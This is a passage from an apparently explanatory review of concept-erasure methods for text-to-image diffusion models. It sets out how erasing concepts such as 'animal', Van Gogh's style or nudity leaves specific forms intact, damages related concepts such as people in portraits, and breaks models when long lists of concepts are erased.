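Saha and colleagues tested six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating four pictures per prompt. CLIP still detected the erased concept in 23% to 34% of the pictures that should not have contained it. Accuracy on the concepts meant to survive fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%. Three models that answer questions about pictures gave similar results.

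In the paper's central example, erasing "car" leaves "red car" intact, and erasing "red car" damages "red bus". Cars were among the hardest objects to erase. The original model drew a recognizable car for 95% of car prompts. After erasure, the share was still 35% with UCE, 61% with MACE, 68% with RECE and 81% with SPM.

Erasing a concept can damage its siblings. When four of the methods erased "cup", CLIP recognized cups less than 10% of the time, and its accuracy on wine glasses fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%. With every method, erasing "blue couch" left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

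One reason may be that similarity works equally in both directions, while "is a kind of" doesn't. Suppose each word has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and a phrase is the sum of its words' vectors. "Car" and "small red wooden car" then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and so do "red car" and "red bus". If an edit spreads in proportion to similarity, erasing "car" would affect "small red wooden car" as much as erasing "red car" would affect "red bus", although the small red wooden car should vanish and the red bus should stay.

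Real text vectors are messier, but the measurements follow this pattern. The erased object reappeared more often when the prompt added more attributes to it. Among the concepts meant to be preserved, those closest to the erased one were damaged the most.

The average damage in SEE is surprisingly large, since most of the 4,992 other prompts have little to do with a car. EraseBench, by contrast, found no loss for houses and balloons. Requests like "large blue rubber zebra" are probably more fragile than "house", so slight damage to the whole model could make many of them fail. The original model's 92% score is suspiciously high for such odd requests, so the checks may have been lenient about attributes.

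### Erasing "animal" and asking for a dog

Saha and colleagues also erased the general words and then prompted for specific things. They counted a failure whenever the picture still showed something in the erased category, such as a dog after erasing "animal". The table shows the CLIP results for seven of the 11 categories, averaged over all six methods.

| Erased word | Example of a child | Still in the category, before | Still in the category, after |
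|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | dog | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| Vehicle | car | 95.7% | 93.9% |
| Food | pizza | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Sports | kite | 88.3% | 83.3% |
| Accessory | umbrella | 91.7% | 79.3% |
| Kitchen | fork | 94.5% | 63.5% |
| Indoor | vase | 86.0% | 60.7% |

Erasing "animal" had no measurable effect on images of specific animals. In seven of the 11 categories, specific members still appeared more than 80% of the time, whichever erasure method was used. The erasures did work on the general words. In the published examples, every method stopped the model from drawing food for the prompt "food", but the model still drew a large pizza when the prompt asked for one.

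Erasing a concept can affect its siblings more than its children. Erasing "vehicle" lowered the success rate for cars, buses and trains by only two points, although it should have removed them. Erasing "cup" roughly halved the rate for wine glasses, which should have been unaffected.

A likely explanation is that people caption a photograph of a dog with the word "dog", not "animal". The model would then make little use of the word "animal" when drawing a dog, so suppressing that word would not change the dog.

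"Kitchen" and "indoor" seem to be exceptions, but both are words for places. CLIP had to choose which of the 11 general words best fitted each picture, so if erasing "kitchen" removed the countertops and left a fork on a blank background, the score could fall even though the fork survived.

### Colors that move to another object

SEE also measures attribute leakage, in which a property meant for one object appears on another. The test prompts name two objects and give an attribute only to the first, as in "a blue couch and a potted plant". After erasing "couch", the researchers checked whether the plant had turned blue.

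Diffusion models mix up attributes even without erasure. In the original model, the second object had the wrong attribute 35% of the time. Erasure raised this to between 52% (UCE) and 61% (SPM) across six methods.

Saha and colleagues report the most leakage for size, but size already leaked 55% of the time in the original model, perhaps because it is hard to tell whether a donut in a close-up is large. Color leakage, in which the target object's color ends up on something else, increased more, from 20% to between 46% and 50% for the four methods with separate figures.

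The researchers looked for a cause in the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word influences each part of a picture. For a prompt describing a wooden bench and a bird, the attention for "wooden" was concentrated on the bench. After they erased "bench" from the model, that attention moved to the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

This describes the leak more than it explains it. The word "wooden" is still in the prompt, and with the bench gone, the bird is the only object left for it to modify. It would be more informative to block the attention between "wooden" and the bird and see whether the bird regains its feathers. The absence of the first object also can't fully explain the leak. When the target was "couch", the methods still drew a large couch between 58% and 66% of the time, but the rate of large donuts in the same prompts rose from 32% to as much as 83%.

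In an ordinary model, attention for an object's name is concentrated when the object appears in the picture and scattered when it is missing. Saha and colleagues found the reverse after erasure. When an erased horse or teddy bear still appeared, attention for its name was scattered across the picture. Methods with more scattered attention also tended to leave more of their targets unerased.

That is a correlation across six methods, so it doesn't establish that scattered attention makes erasure fail. It might instead mean that something other than the name now produces the object. This is plausible because Gandikota and colleagues found that self-attention layers can contribute a car's features without the word "car".

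### Starry Night without Van Gogh

An artist's style also has specific forms, such as famous paintings. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) used SPM to erase "Van Gogh style" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then prompted it for a painting of a starry night. The model still produced a picture in Van Gogh's style, although the prompt didn't mention him.

They tested this more systematically with 11 erasure methods and 18 targets, including objects, artists, characters and celebrities. For most targets, GPT-4o wrote prompts that suggested the target without naming it, and the researchers selected ones that had produced it in the original model. Each edited picture then received a score:

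score = λ × cosine similarity between the original picture and the edited picture

Here λ is 0 if two separate checks both find the target in the edited picture, and 1 otherwise. A high score means the target is gone but the rest of the picture has changed little.

For Van Gogh, seven of the 11 methods scored zero, meaning the checks found his style in every picture, and two more scored below 0.02. When the prompts named him, all 11 scored at least 0.94 on a similar scale that compares captions instead of pictures. Testing only with the artist's name would have made every method appear to work.

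The two methods that did better on the indirect prompts had other problems. SDD scored 0.58, but its CLIP score on everyday captions dropped to 31% of the original model's, so it had evidently stopped following most prompts. Receler scored 0.23 and kept its general ability, but it damaged similar artists more than any other method in EraseBench. This suggests that erasing more of a target's specific forms can also damage more of its siblings.

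The checks may sometimes have detected the subject rather than the style, since a swirling night sky suggests Van Gogh however it is painted. But the problem isn't limited to artists. Eight of the 11 methods scored zero on indirect prompts about dogs, while all 11 scored above 0.5 for the tench, a freshwater fish.

Some of the failures with animals occurred because the method had not erased the animal even when the prompt named it. With Fuchi and Takagi's version of ESD, prompts that named cats or dogs still produced them every time, whereas ESD cut recognizable cats to 14% in Amara and colleagues' tests. Van Gogh is a clearer case because the same methods succeeded when the prompt named him.

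### What a broad harm word covers

"Violence" is more like "dog" than "tench" because it has many forms and people can describe it in many ways. A developer who erases "violence" and tests the model only with that word may be falsely reassured, like one who erases "food" and never tests "pizza". The edited model could still generate particular kinds of violence, while its images of harmless siblings such as boxing matches and surgery get worse.

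These experiments used everyday objects and artists, so the risk for words describing harmful content is partly an inference. Steering tests by Xiang and colleagues give some direct evidence for it. The phrase "illegal activity" alone suppressed violent pictures much less than a longer list that included "weapons".

ESD-u, trained to erase only the word "nudity", removed most nudity from images generated from I2P prompts, although few of the prompts mentioned it. Erasing a broad word can therefore suppress specific cases if the method edits the layers that hold visual features, but this does some damage to unrelated objects.

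Amara and colleagues included a safety-related list that could test both directions. It pairs "nudity" with the Venus de Milo, "fight" with boxing and "blood" with veins. A developer would need to add specific forms of each harm and score them separately, because an average could hide a form that the erasure missed entirely.

Erasing "animal" had no effect on dogs, even though a dog is an animal by definition. Gore isn't a kind of nudity, so there is even less reason to expect suppressing nudity to reduce violence through the meaning of the words. This makes the weak transfer from nudity to violence in ESD unsurprising, and suggests that the much broader transfer in AlignGuard's adapters came from something other than the meaning of the harm categories.

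Naming an object's specific variants helps erase it, but Saha and colleagues found that erasing the variants one after another removed the object far more thoroughly than erasing them all at once. When they erased all 63 variants of "couch" together, the models still drew couches. Erasing variants one by one takes dozens of edits for a single object, and each edit may damage a sibling.

Protecting a concept's siblings can undo its erasure. Amara and colleagues erased "cat" while using the method's option to preserve related animals, adding the tiger, the panther and others to the protected list one at a time. The related animals partly recovered, though some distortions remained. But as the list grew, the model generated cats more often.

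## Losing people when nudity is removed

After ESD erased "lock" from a model, many of the keys in its images disappeared too, even though locks often appear without keys. Nudity is tied more closely to people, since it almost never appears without a person. A model trained to avoid nudity may therefore learn to avoid people, and a test that relies on a nudity detector will count an image of an empty room as a success.

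In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted nudity-erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for ordinary portraits of "a person". An automatic check detected a person in 97% of the original model's portraits, but in 11% after erasure with STEREO, one of the methods hardest to circumvent.

### How a person becomes part of the target

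Suppose the word "nudity" changes the noise prediction by (0.6, 0.8), where the first number represents a person and the second represents bare skin. ESD at η = 1 trains the model to change it by (−0.6, −0.8) instead, which steers images away from people as well as bare skin. Mapping "nudity" to an empty prompt gives (0, 0), which also loses the person. Mapping it to "a clothed person" gives (0.6, 0), which removes only the bare skin.

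Zhang and colleagues recommend replacing nudity with specific clothing, such as professional clothes that cover the whole body. They warn that an unrelated replacement can remove the person's features and produce confusing pictures.

Removing nudity can also affect harmless prompts that contain the word "person". Kim and colleagues suggest this happens because CLIP gives overlapping representations to concepts that appear together. They divide the concepts that appear with the one being removed into harmful ones, such as "naked", and benign ones, such as "person". They call the benign ones CARE, for "co-occurring associated retained concepts". Their other examples of CARE are the stars in Van Gogh's paintings and the fresh water around a tench.

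### Counting the people who remain

To score a model, the researchers give it prompts such as "a person depicted in plain profile portrait". CLIP then compares each picture with the word "person" and 80 names of everyday objects. The CARE score is the share of pictures for which "person" is the best match:

CARE score = (1/S) × Σ 1[CLIP(picture, "person") ≥ CLIP(picture, w) for every other word w]

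S is the number of pictures, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a picture counts if its similarity is 0.24 to "person" and at most 0.22 to anything else. Random guessing would score about 0.01.

| Model | CARE score for "person" | CLIP score on everyday captions | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.3136 | 14.12 |
| SPM | 0.96 | 0.3125 | 14.62 |
| MACE | 0.95 | 0.2931 | 12.70 |
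| ReCARE (their own method) | 0.94 | 0.3053 | 13.85 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.3045 | 13.75 |
| UCE | 0.83 | 0.3117 | 14.31 |
| AGE | 0.79 | 0.3006 | 11.25 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.2925 | 15.53 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.2907 | 17.83 |

The loss of people barely shows in the usual quality scores. MACE and AdvUnlearn have almost the same CLIP score, although MACE kept nearly all the people in its images and AdvUnlearn lost most of them. AGE, which searches for its own replacement concepts, has the best FID in the table but lost about a fifth of its recognizable people. Bui and colleagues took AGE's good FID after nudity erasure as a sign that it preserved other concepts effectively.

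AdvUnlearn and STEREO rank last on both FID and CLIP score, so these metrics reflect the damage. But a 7% fall in CLIP score looks minor, even though it accompanied falls of 63% and 89% in the CARE score.

Kim and colleagues also had people check whether the pictures contained a person, stars or fresh water. Across methods and targets, these counts correlated with the CARE score at 0.905. STEREO's portraits were an exception, because many contained a figure but it was degraded and barely recognizable. Its score of 0.11 therefore reflects both missing people and badly drawn ones.

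### A second encoder gives a different ranking

The researchers repeated the scoring with SigLIP, a pair of image and text networks similar to CLIP. In their table, AdvUnlearn scores 0.80 with SigLIP, the highest of the 11 models, while the original model scores 0.47. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. These results contradict the researchers' report that the methods kept their relative order and that AdvUnlearn remained the weakest.

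The 0.80 could be a misprint for 0.08, which would fit the text. Even then, the correlation would be only about 0.66, and STEREO would tie with UCE and beat ESD and AGE. SigLIP may be unreliable on these portraits, since it detected a person in fewer than half of those from the original model. The human counts are stronger evidence that people disappeared, but small differences between methods are unreliable, since CLIP's score for RECE is 0.83 in one table and 0.96 in another.

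### "Woman" survives better than "person"

Kim and colleagues also tested other words for people and figures.

| Word in the prompt | ReCARE | AGE | AdvUnlearn | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Human | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Woman | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Lady | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Girl | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

After AdvUnlearn, the model could still generate women from the prompt "a woman" but mostly failed to generate people from "a person", so it evidently still had visual knowledge of people. AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder, which may have changed what some words produce while leaving that knowledge largely intact. If so, testing a single word can give a badly wrong estimate of the damage.

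It is surprising that "woman" survives better, because these models closely tie nudity to women's bodies. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) reports that "nudity" correlates strongly with "female breast", while "person" is closer to "feet". Protecting the word "person" might therefore preserve feet better than the shape of a clothed woman. The CARE score can't detect that kind of damage, since a badly drawn woman may still match "woman" better than "chair". The test also included no words for men, so it can't show whether removing nudity harms images of women more than images of men.

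Detectors may add their own bias. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion's built-in safety filter flagged 36 of 4,614 pictures in a test. Women made up 35% of the source images but 52% of the flagged ones with a gender label. That is only about 16 women out of 31, which is too few to be sure of a bias, and the model may have drawn women in more revealing ways. If the filter does overreact to women, a model that draws fewer of them could get a better safety score.

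### Protecting the people during erasure

ReCARE, the remedy of Kim and colleagues, builds a list of benign companions and trains the model to keep them:

1. Generate 500 pictures of a nude person. For each one, find the 50 words in CLIP's vocabulary that match it best, then keep the 100 words that recur most often.
2. Sort these words into six clusters. Discard the cluster closest to "nudity", which contains words like "naked", and the one farthest away, which contains irrelevant words.
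3. Remove words from the other clusters that still lean toward nudity, such as "stripped". For a typical target, 40 to 70 words remain. The list for nudity includes "person", "figure", "limb" and "goddess".
4. Find new text vectors that can still make a partly erased model produce nudity. STEREO uses the same procedure.
5. Train the model to suppress "nudity" and those vectors while keeping its original predictions for the benign words.

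The loss for the last step is

loss = ‖ε_old(benign) − ε_new(benign)‖² + ‖[ε_old(benign) − ε_erase] − ε_new(nudity)‖²

Here ε_erase is the average prediction for the nudity terms. The first half keeps the benign words unchanged, and the second half moves the nudity terms toward the benign words' prediction minus the nudity direction.

The whole procedure took about 30 minutes on one graphics card. ReCARE's CARE score was 0.94, and NudeNet found no explicit nudity in 440 test pictures. An attack that learns a new text vector to bring nudity back succeeded 11% of the time against ReCARE and 20% of the time against STEREO. A model can therefore suppress nudity heavily and still generate people, at least in portraits.

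However, the test was fairly easy for ReCARE because its protected list included "person" and the other words tested. Testing words left off the list, such as "swimmer" or "ballet dancer", would show whether the protection extends beyond it.

Filtering the list may also matter less than having a suitable list. With the unfiltered 100 words, the CARE score was still 0.88, although the attack succeeded 27% of the time. Raising the weight of the protective half of the loss from 1 to 1.5 lowered the CARE score to 0.82, although a higher weight should raise the score. CARE scores may therefore differ by several hundredths between training runs.

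In an earlier experiment, Kim and colleagues varied the words that STEREO protected and used an object detector to look for people in its pictures of "a person". Protecting "person" kept people in 64% of the pictures, while protecting "figure" kept them in 92%. Protecting harmless things that GPT-5 listed as accompanying nudity, such as beaches, saunas and museums, kept people in 68%.

The paper combines resistance to attack, CLIP score and CARE score into one overall score, and ReCARE has the highest for nudity, at 0.76. But the nudity scores listed for five other methods are the same as their scores for Van Gogh or tench, and don't match what the paper's formula gives for their nudity results. Recalculating raises SPM's score from 0.30 to 0.67, so ReCARE still leads, but by much less than in the paper's table.

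### Videos that lose their subject

The same problem occurs in video generators. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models*, ran an object detector on videos made before and after nudity suppression to measure person retention, the share of frames with a person in the original video that still have one afterwards. They counted suppression as successful if fewer than four of 16 sampled frames showed nudity.

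| Method on the CogVideoX generator | Nudity suppressed | Person retention |
|---|---|---|
| T2VUnlearning | 88.0% | 33.4% |
| SIRUS | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| SAFREE | 52.0% | 75.2% |
| VideoEraser | 52.0% | 73.7% |

T2VUnlearning changes the generator's weights, while Chen and Feng's own method, SIRUS, steers generation instead. SIRUS weakens the prompt words that resemble the target, then subtracts a push toward nudity during denoising. It limits the size of that push relative to the push from the rest of the prompt.

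T2VUnlearning scores eight points higher than SIRUS on suppression alone, but SIRUS scores higher if success also requires a person in the video. If every original video contained a person, and each suppressed video showed that person either throughout or not at all, then at most 33% of T2VUnlearning's videos could show a person without nudity, compared with at least 58% of SIRUS's.

SIRUS also has a trade-off. Without its subtraction step, it retained people in 87.9% of frames but suppressed nudity in only 42% of videos. Some people may also have disappeared because of ordinary variation, since any change to the denoising process can alter a video's composition.

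### Swimmers, nursing mothers and statues

Researchers have rarely tested how nudity erasure affects images of swimwear, breastfeeding, medical subjects or classical art. Most of the evidence comes from detectors, prompt filters and unedited models, so it gives reasons to expect losses but doesn't measure them.

Some safety tests would penalize a model for drawing a swimmer. Li and colleagues count exposed feet, armpits, bellies and male chests as nudity, so a man in swimming trunks would count as a failure. A model could improve its score by drawing him fully clothed or leaving him out. Tests can penalize art in a similar way. The AI judge used by Lee and colleagues gave a nude statue the worst rating.

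The models also link art with nudity. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) describes a prompt that named Milo Manara, an artist known for erotic comics, and asked for a character "with clothes". Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 still drew nude women. Erasing nudity could plausibly weaken the styles of artists whose names are linked to it in this way.

Kim and colleagues tested one word with a classical association, "venus", which scored 0.91 with AGE, 0.60 with AdvUnlearn and 0.31 with STEREO. This is weak evidence about art, because the alternatives were everyday objects and a picture of the planet might also pass. A proper test would prompt the model for particular statues and have people judge whether it had covered, distorted or replaced them.

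Image services that filter prompts for nudity also reject harmless requests. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that every service tested except Midjourney rejected a request for "a breastfeeding baby". All of them blocked prompts containing "nude", including one for visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum. A filter can block a picture that the underlying model is able to draw, so these results do not show what erasure would do, but a test of nudity erasure ought to include these harmless requests.

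### Damage beyond the human body

Yousaf and colleagues used TIFA, the score based on questions about each caption's content, to look for hidden losses on general prompts. AdvUnlearn had the lowest average attack success of the methods they compared, at 0.4%, but its TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 63.1. On questions about activities, many of which presumably involve people, the score fell from 68.2 to 49.9.

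Losing people and losing general ability are partly separate problems. In tests by Kim and colleagues, MACE kept "person" almost intact, but its TIFA score fell by 18%, with the largest loss on food. STEREO did far worse on "person", but its TIFA score fell by only 8%. A developer who checks only one measure could choose a model that does badly on the other.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the general loss to text vectors crowding together. They scale the vectors of harmless prompts to length 1 and measure their average squared distance from the mean vector. After AdvUnlearn, this spread was 72% of its original value, and methods with less spread tended to have lower TIFA scores. If the vectors for "three golden retrievers" and "two golden retrievers" move closer together, the image model has less information to tell them apart. This crowding might also explain why some words for people failed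 in AdvUnlearn while others still worked, though nobody has tested this.

The proposed remedy, SAGE, penalizes a loss of spread and preserves the similarities between neighboring prompts. Its TIFA score was 75.4, close to the original model's, and attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time on average. But preserving the similarities exactly brought some nudity back. In a smaller test, 4.3% of attacks succeeded against that version, compared with 1.1% against the final version, which shifts the vectors toward "nudity" before comparing them. Harmless prompts can evidently retain links to nudity that an attacker can use.

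### Safety scores and missing people

The methods that erase nudity most strongly may score well on safety partly because their images contain fewer people. Kim and colleagues ran NudeNet on images generated from all 4,703 I2P prompts. The last column below estimates how many detections would remain if erasure had only removed people, at the rate implied by the CARE score.

| Model | CARE score for "person" | NudeNet detections | Detections expected from missing people alone |
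|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 209 | 209 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 80 | 192 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 37 | 203 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 35 | 78 |
| AGE | 0.79 | 31 | 170 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 20 | 24 |

Missing or unrecognizable people could account for nearly all of the fall in violence for STEREO and about three-quarters of it for AdvUnlearn, but they explain little of it for ESD or AGE. However, when researchers measured an ESD model again, they found a 7% fall in violence, which is close to ESD's estimated 8% loss of people.

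These estimates are rough upper limits for STEREO and AdvUnlearn. Few I2P prompts use the word "person", and AdvUnlearn did much better with "woman". NudeNet may also detect nudity on a figure too degraded for CLIP to recognize. Running a person detector on the same I2P pictures would give a direct estimate.

Across the ten erased models, those with fewer detections tended to have lower CARE scores (rank correlation 0.86). The link isn't inevitable, since ReCARE had almost as few detections as AdvUnlearn but kept far more people in its images.

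*UnHype* (Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) lists NudeNet's detections for each body part on I2P. NudeNet found 63 exposed feet in the original model's pictures, 39 in MACE's, and none in those from STEREO or UnHype, the paper's own method. Shoes or tighter framing could explain the missing feet, but so could missing people. In either case, a model gets a better total count by removing feet, although that was not the goal.

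A model that still generates people after nudity is removed can also be penalized for nudity that isn't in its pictures. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that the detector NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 pictures in which a stricter check found no recognizable explicit anatomy. Covered people, male torsos and armor could all trigger it. In *TEA* (2026), NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the pictures that the unedited FLUX.1-dev model made from one set of adversarial prompts. LlavaGuard, an AI judge trained for safety ratings, found sexual content or nudity in only 11.5% of the same pictures.

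When scoring models, Kil and colleagues give no credit for a picture that has lost the requested content, which their judge labels "not relevant". Their steering method finds the regions that match "naked body" and pushes only those toward "clothed person", so that the model draws a clothed person in place of the nude one.

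## Erasing many concepts and testing those left out

Most of the erasures described so far removed one concept, or a few dozen at most. A company that wanted to honor every artist's objection, or to remove every kind of gore, would have to erase hundreds. When Bui and colleagues erased 25 objects together, the model got worse at generating even unrelated objects, so erasing hundreds could do much more damage.

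When a method erases a long list of concepts, harmless concepts left off the list should survive. Harmful ones left off it should disappear too, because nobody can name every harm in advance. These are separate tests of how well the method generalizes, because success on one can mean failure on the other. For example, a model that produces only noise generates no unlisted harms but also no harmless concepts.

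### Erasing a whole list in one calculation

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced training with a calculation that takes less than a minute. Their method, UCE, edits the two matrices that turn text vectors into the keys and values of cross-attention. The user supplies a list of names to erase, a replacement for each (such as "art" for an artist's name), and a list of names to protect. UCE then finds the matrix W that minimizes

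loss = Σ ‖W c − W_old r‖² + Σ ‖W p − W_old p‖²

The first sum runs over the erased names. It makes the output for each erased vector c match the old output for its replacement r. The second sum runs over the protected names p and keeps their outputs as they were. Because the loss consists only of squared errors, it has an exact solution:

W = W_old (Σ r cᵀ + Σ p pᵀ) (Σ c cᵀ + Σ p pᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors cover every direction in the text space, so the researchers also protect each coordinate direction. This discourages large changes in general but does not specifically protect a concept that is on neither list.

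The effect on such a concept depends on its vector. If W leaves the outputs for two vectors unchanged, it does the same for any weighted sum of them. An unnamed artist whose vector is roughly a weighted sum of protected ones therefore changes little, while one whose vector is close to a weighted sum of erased artists' vectors shifts toward "art".

Protecting one artist from an edit can make the edit change another artist more. Suppose the erased artist's text vector is (1, 0) and two other artists have vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). If neither is protected, the smallest edit that erases the first artist changes each of the others by 80% as much. Protecting the artist at (0.8, 0.6) reduces that artist's change to zero but raises the other's to 160%. Text vectors in the first versions of Stable Diffusion have 768 numbers instead of two, which leaves more room to avoid such conflicts, but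 long lists use up that room.

### From one artist to a thousand

To find the limit, Gandikota and colleagues erased some of 1,000 artists and protected the rest. They then generated pictures from everyday captions, which were on neither list. Besides the usual scores, they used LPIPS to compare the edited model's pictures with the original model's. LPIPS measures the difference between two pictures using the features of a recognition network, and is 0 if they are identical.

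| Artists erased | Artists protected | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | – | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 1 | 999 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

The pictures changed steadily from the first erasure, but they still matched their captions well until somewhere between 100 and 500 erasures, after which the model broke down. A thousand names can cover most of a 768-dimensional space, so erasing all of them probably pushes nearly every prompt toward "art".

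The protected list shrank as the erased list grew, so the table can't show which change caused the damage. A separate test suggests that the size of the protected list matters a great deal. The researchers erased only ten artists, varied the number they protected, and checked 100 artists on neither list. They had to protect about 500 artists, or 50 for each one erased, to keep the unlisted artists almost unchanged.

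They also measured how erasing more artists affected the artists who were not erased. This interference was negligible with 50 or fewer erasures and increased past 100. In the published examples, image quality changed visibly after 300 erasures, and the pictures began to lose their artistic nuance after about 1,000. The interference measurements use LPIPS, which measures how much an image changes rather than whether it gets worse, so a different but equally good imitation of an artist who was not erased would count as interference.

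### A hundred celebrities erased, a hundred kept

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, tested survival more directly by asking a celebrity detector whom it recognized. Their method has three stages:

1. Remove traces of the target from the other words in the prompt. The text encoder mixes information between words, so Stable Diffusion can draw a puppy even after the vector for "puppy" has been swapped for that of the end marker. A calculation much like UCE's maps each surrounding word to its version in a prompt without the target.
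2. Train a rank-1 adapter for each target. It weakens the attention from the target's name to the parts of the picture where the target would appear.
3. Merge the adapters with another calculation, which looks for one matrix that reproduces each adapter's output on its own target and keeps the original output for protected concepts.

The second stage trains mostly on the later, less noisy denoising steps. Early steps produce only a vague face, which could become Paul Walker or Paul Wesley, so training on those steps to erase one could harm the other.

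The researchers erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried to keep 100 others, including Bill Murray, who shares a first name with the erased Bill Clinton. They generated 2,500 pictures for each group.

| Model | Erased celebrities recognized | Kept celebrities recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| First stage only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| Adapters averaged, all denoising steps | 0.1% | 32.2% |
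| Adapters merged by calculation, all denoising steps | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| Full method | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Averaging the adapters erased nearly everyone, including two-thirds of the people it was supposed to keep. The merging calculation roughly halved that loss, and concentrating on the later steps prevented most of what remained. How a method combines its edits can therefore matter as much as how many it makes.

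However, Lu and colleagues included the 100 kept celebrities in the protection term, so this group was not truly held out. They also raised the term's weight from 0.8 when erasing one celebrity to 20 when erasing 100. Even with this protection, the kept group lost a tenth of its recognizable pictures. The experiment doesn't show how erasure affected celebrities on neither list.

Later work found problems with much shorter lists. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) reports that MACE's domain-specific accuracy fell from 92.87% to 79.87% when the number of erased objects rose from 10 to 20. It also describes interference between domains, where erasing celebrities makes objects worse. General words above the targets in the concept hierarchy are especially hard to preserve, and the paper's own method scored only slightly higher on them than MACE did (CLIP scores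 of 26.33 and 25.91).

### When all of art becomes a neighbor

Lu and colleagues repeated the design with 100 erased and 100 kept artists. The table shows how far the CLIP score fell for each group and for everyday captions, calculated from the published scores. All three scores started at about 30.

| Method | Fall for erased artists | Fall for kept artists | Fall for everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
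| ESD-x | 8.7 | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| ESD-u | 10.0 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| UCE | 8.3 | 3.2 | 12.2 |
| MACE | 7.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

ESD does not use a list of concepts to protect, and the styles of the artists it was meant to keep degraded almost as much as those of the erased artists. When ESD-x erased one artist at a time, people noticed little change in other styles. With 100 targets, it could no longer separate one artist from another. Everyday pictures still matched their captions fairly well, so the damage had spread to art in general but mostly not beyond it.

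Gandikota and colleagues saw the same boundary in their original ESD work, when they erased individual paintings that Stable Diffusion had memorized. They trained on the real image of each painting rather than on generated images. Erasing *The Starry Night* alone had little effect on other memorized paintings or on Van Gogh's style. Erasing several paintings at once disturbed other memorized artworks but hardly changed pictures that were not art. They measured this with LPIPS too, so the results show that the other artworks changed but not how many became unrecognizable.

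UCE did the reverse, preserving the kept artists better than ESD did but badly degrading everyday pictures. We would expect this from its loss, which protects only the concepts on a given list, if Lu and colleagues listed the kept artists, as they seem to have done with the celebrities.

UCE's FID seems to depend more on the ratio of erased to protected artists than on the number erased. It was 77.72 in this test, with 100 artists erased and 100 protected. In the UCE developers' own test, erasing 100 and protecting 900 gave 15.09, while erasing 500 and protecting 500 gave 72.40. However, the two tests used different artists and possibly different settings.

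MACE's small loss on everyday captions calls for similar caution because its protection term draws on MS-COCO, which also supplied the test captions. Neither the kept artists nor the everyday captions were a clean held-out set, so MACE's advantage might shrink on concepts its protection term doesn't cover.

### All 723 harmful concepts at once

Before comparing three older methods with AlignGuard, Liu and colleagues tried to suppress an even longer list of concepts with each one, all 723 harmful concepts in CoProV2. They then started again using only the names of the seven categories, such as "violence" and "hate". The inappropriate rates below are for CoProV2's test prompts and the human-written prompts in Unsafe Diffusion.

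| Method | Targets | Rate, CoProV2 | Rate, Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.51 | 0.52 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| SLD | 7 categories | 0.27 | 0.30 | 71.45 | 32.24 |
| SLD | 723 concepts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 72.48 | 32.49 |
| ESD-u | 7 categories | 0.22 | 0.21 | 72.98 | 29.61 |
| ESD-u | 723 concepts | 0.10 | 0.12 | 117.29 | 19.01 |
| UCE | 7 categories | 0.33 | 0.38 | 72.01 | 32.01 |
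| UCE | 723 concepts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 245.36 | 3.06 |

The paper's main text reports that all three methods collapsed, but the table shows a collapse only for ESD-u and UCE. SLD worked about equally well with either list, though it may not have used most of the long one. CLIP's text encoder reads at most 77 tokens, so if the researchers supplied the concepts as a single text, SLD would have received only the first few dozen concepts.

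UCE had the lowest unsafe rates in the table because it had almost stopped following prompts. Liu and colleagues warn that a low rate can come from a collapsed model. But the same UCE model scored 0.25 on I2P, which is puzzling because a model with a CLIP score of 3 should produce much the same meaningless pictures for any set of prompts. Either Q16 flagged something in those pictures or the table contains an error.

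The list itself made collapse likely. It contains ordinary words such as "knife", "cut" and "fight", whose harmless uses would disappear along with the harmful ones. Its 723 names could also span most of a 768-dimensional text space, leaving few directions that UCE wouldn't alter unless it was also given a long list of concepts to protect.

These methods broke the models when the list of names was long enough to cover the harms. Using only seven names kept the models working, but those names were too vague to cover the harms. AlignGuard avoided this tradeoff by training on pairs of pictures.

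### Larger models resist the edit

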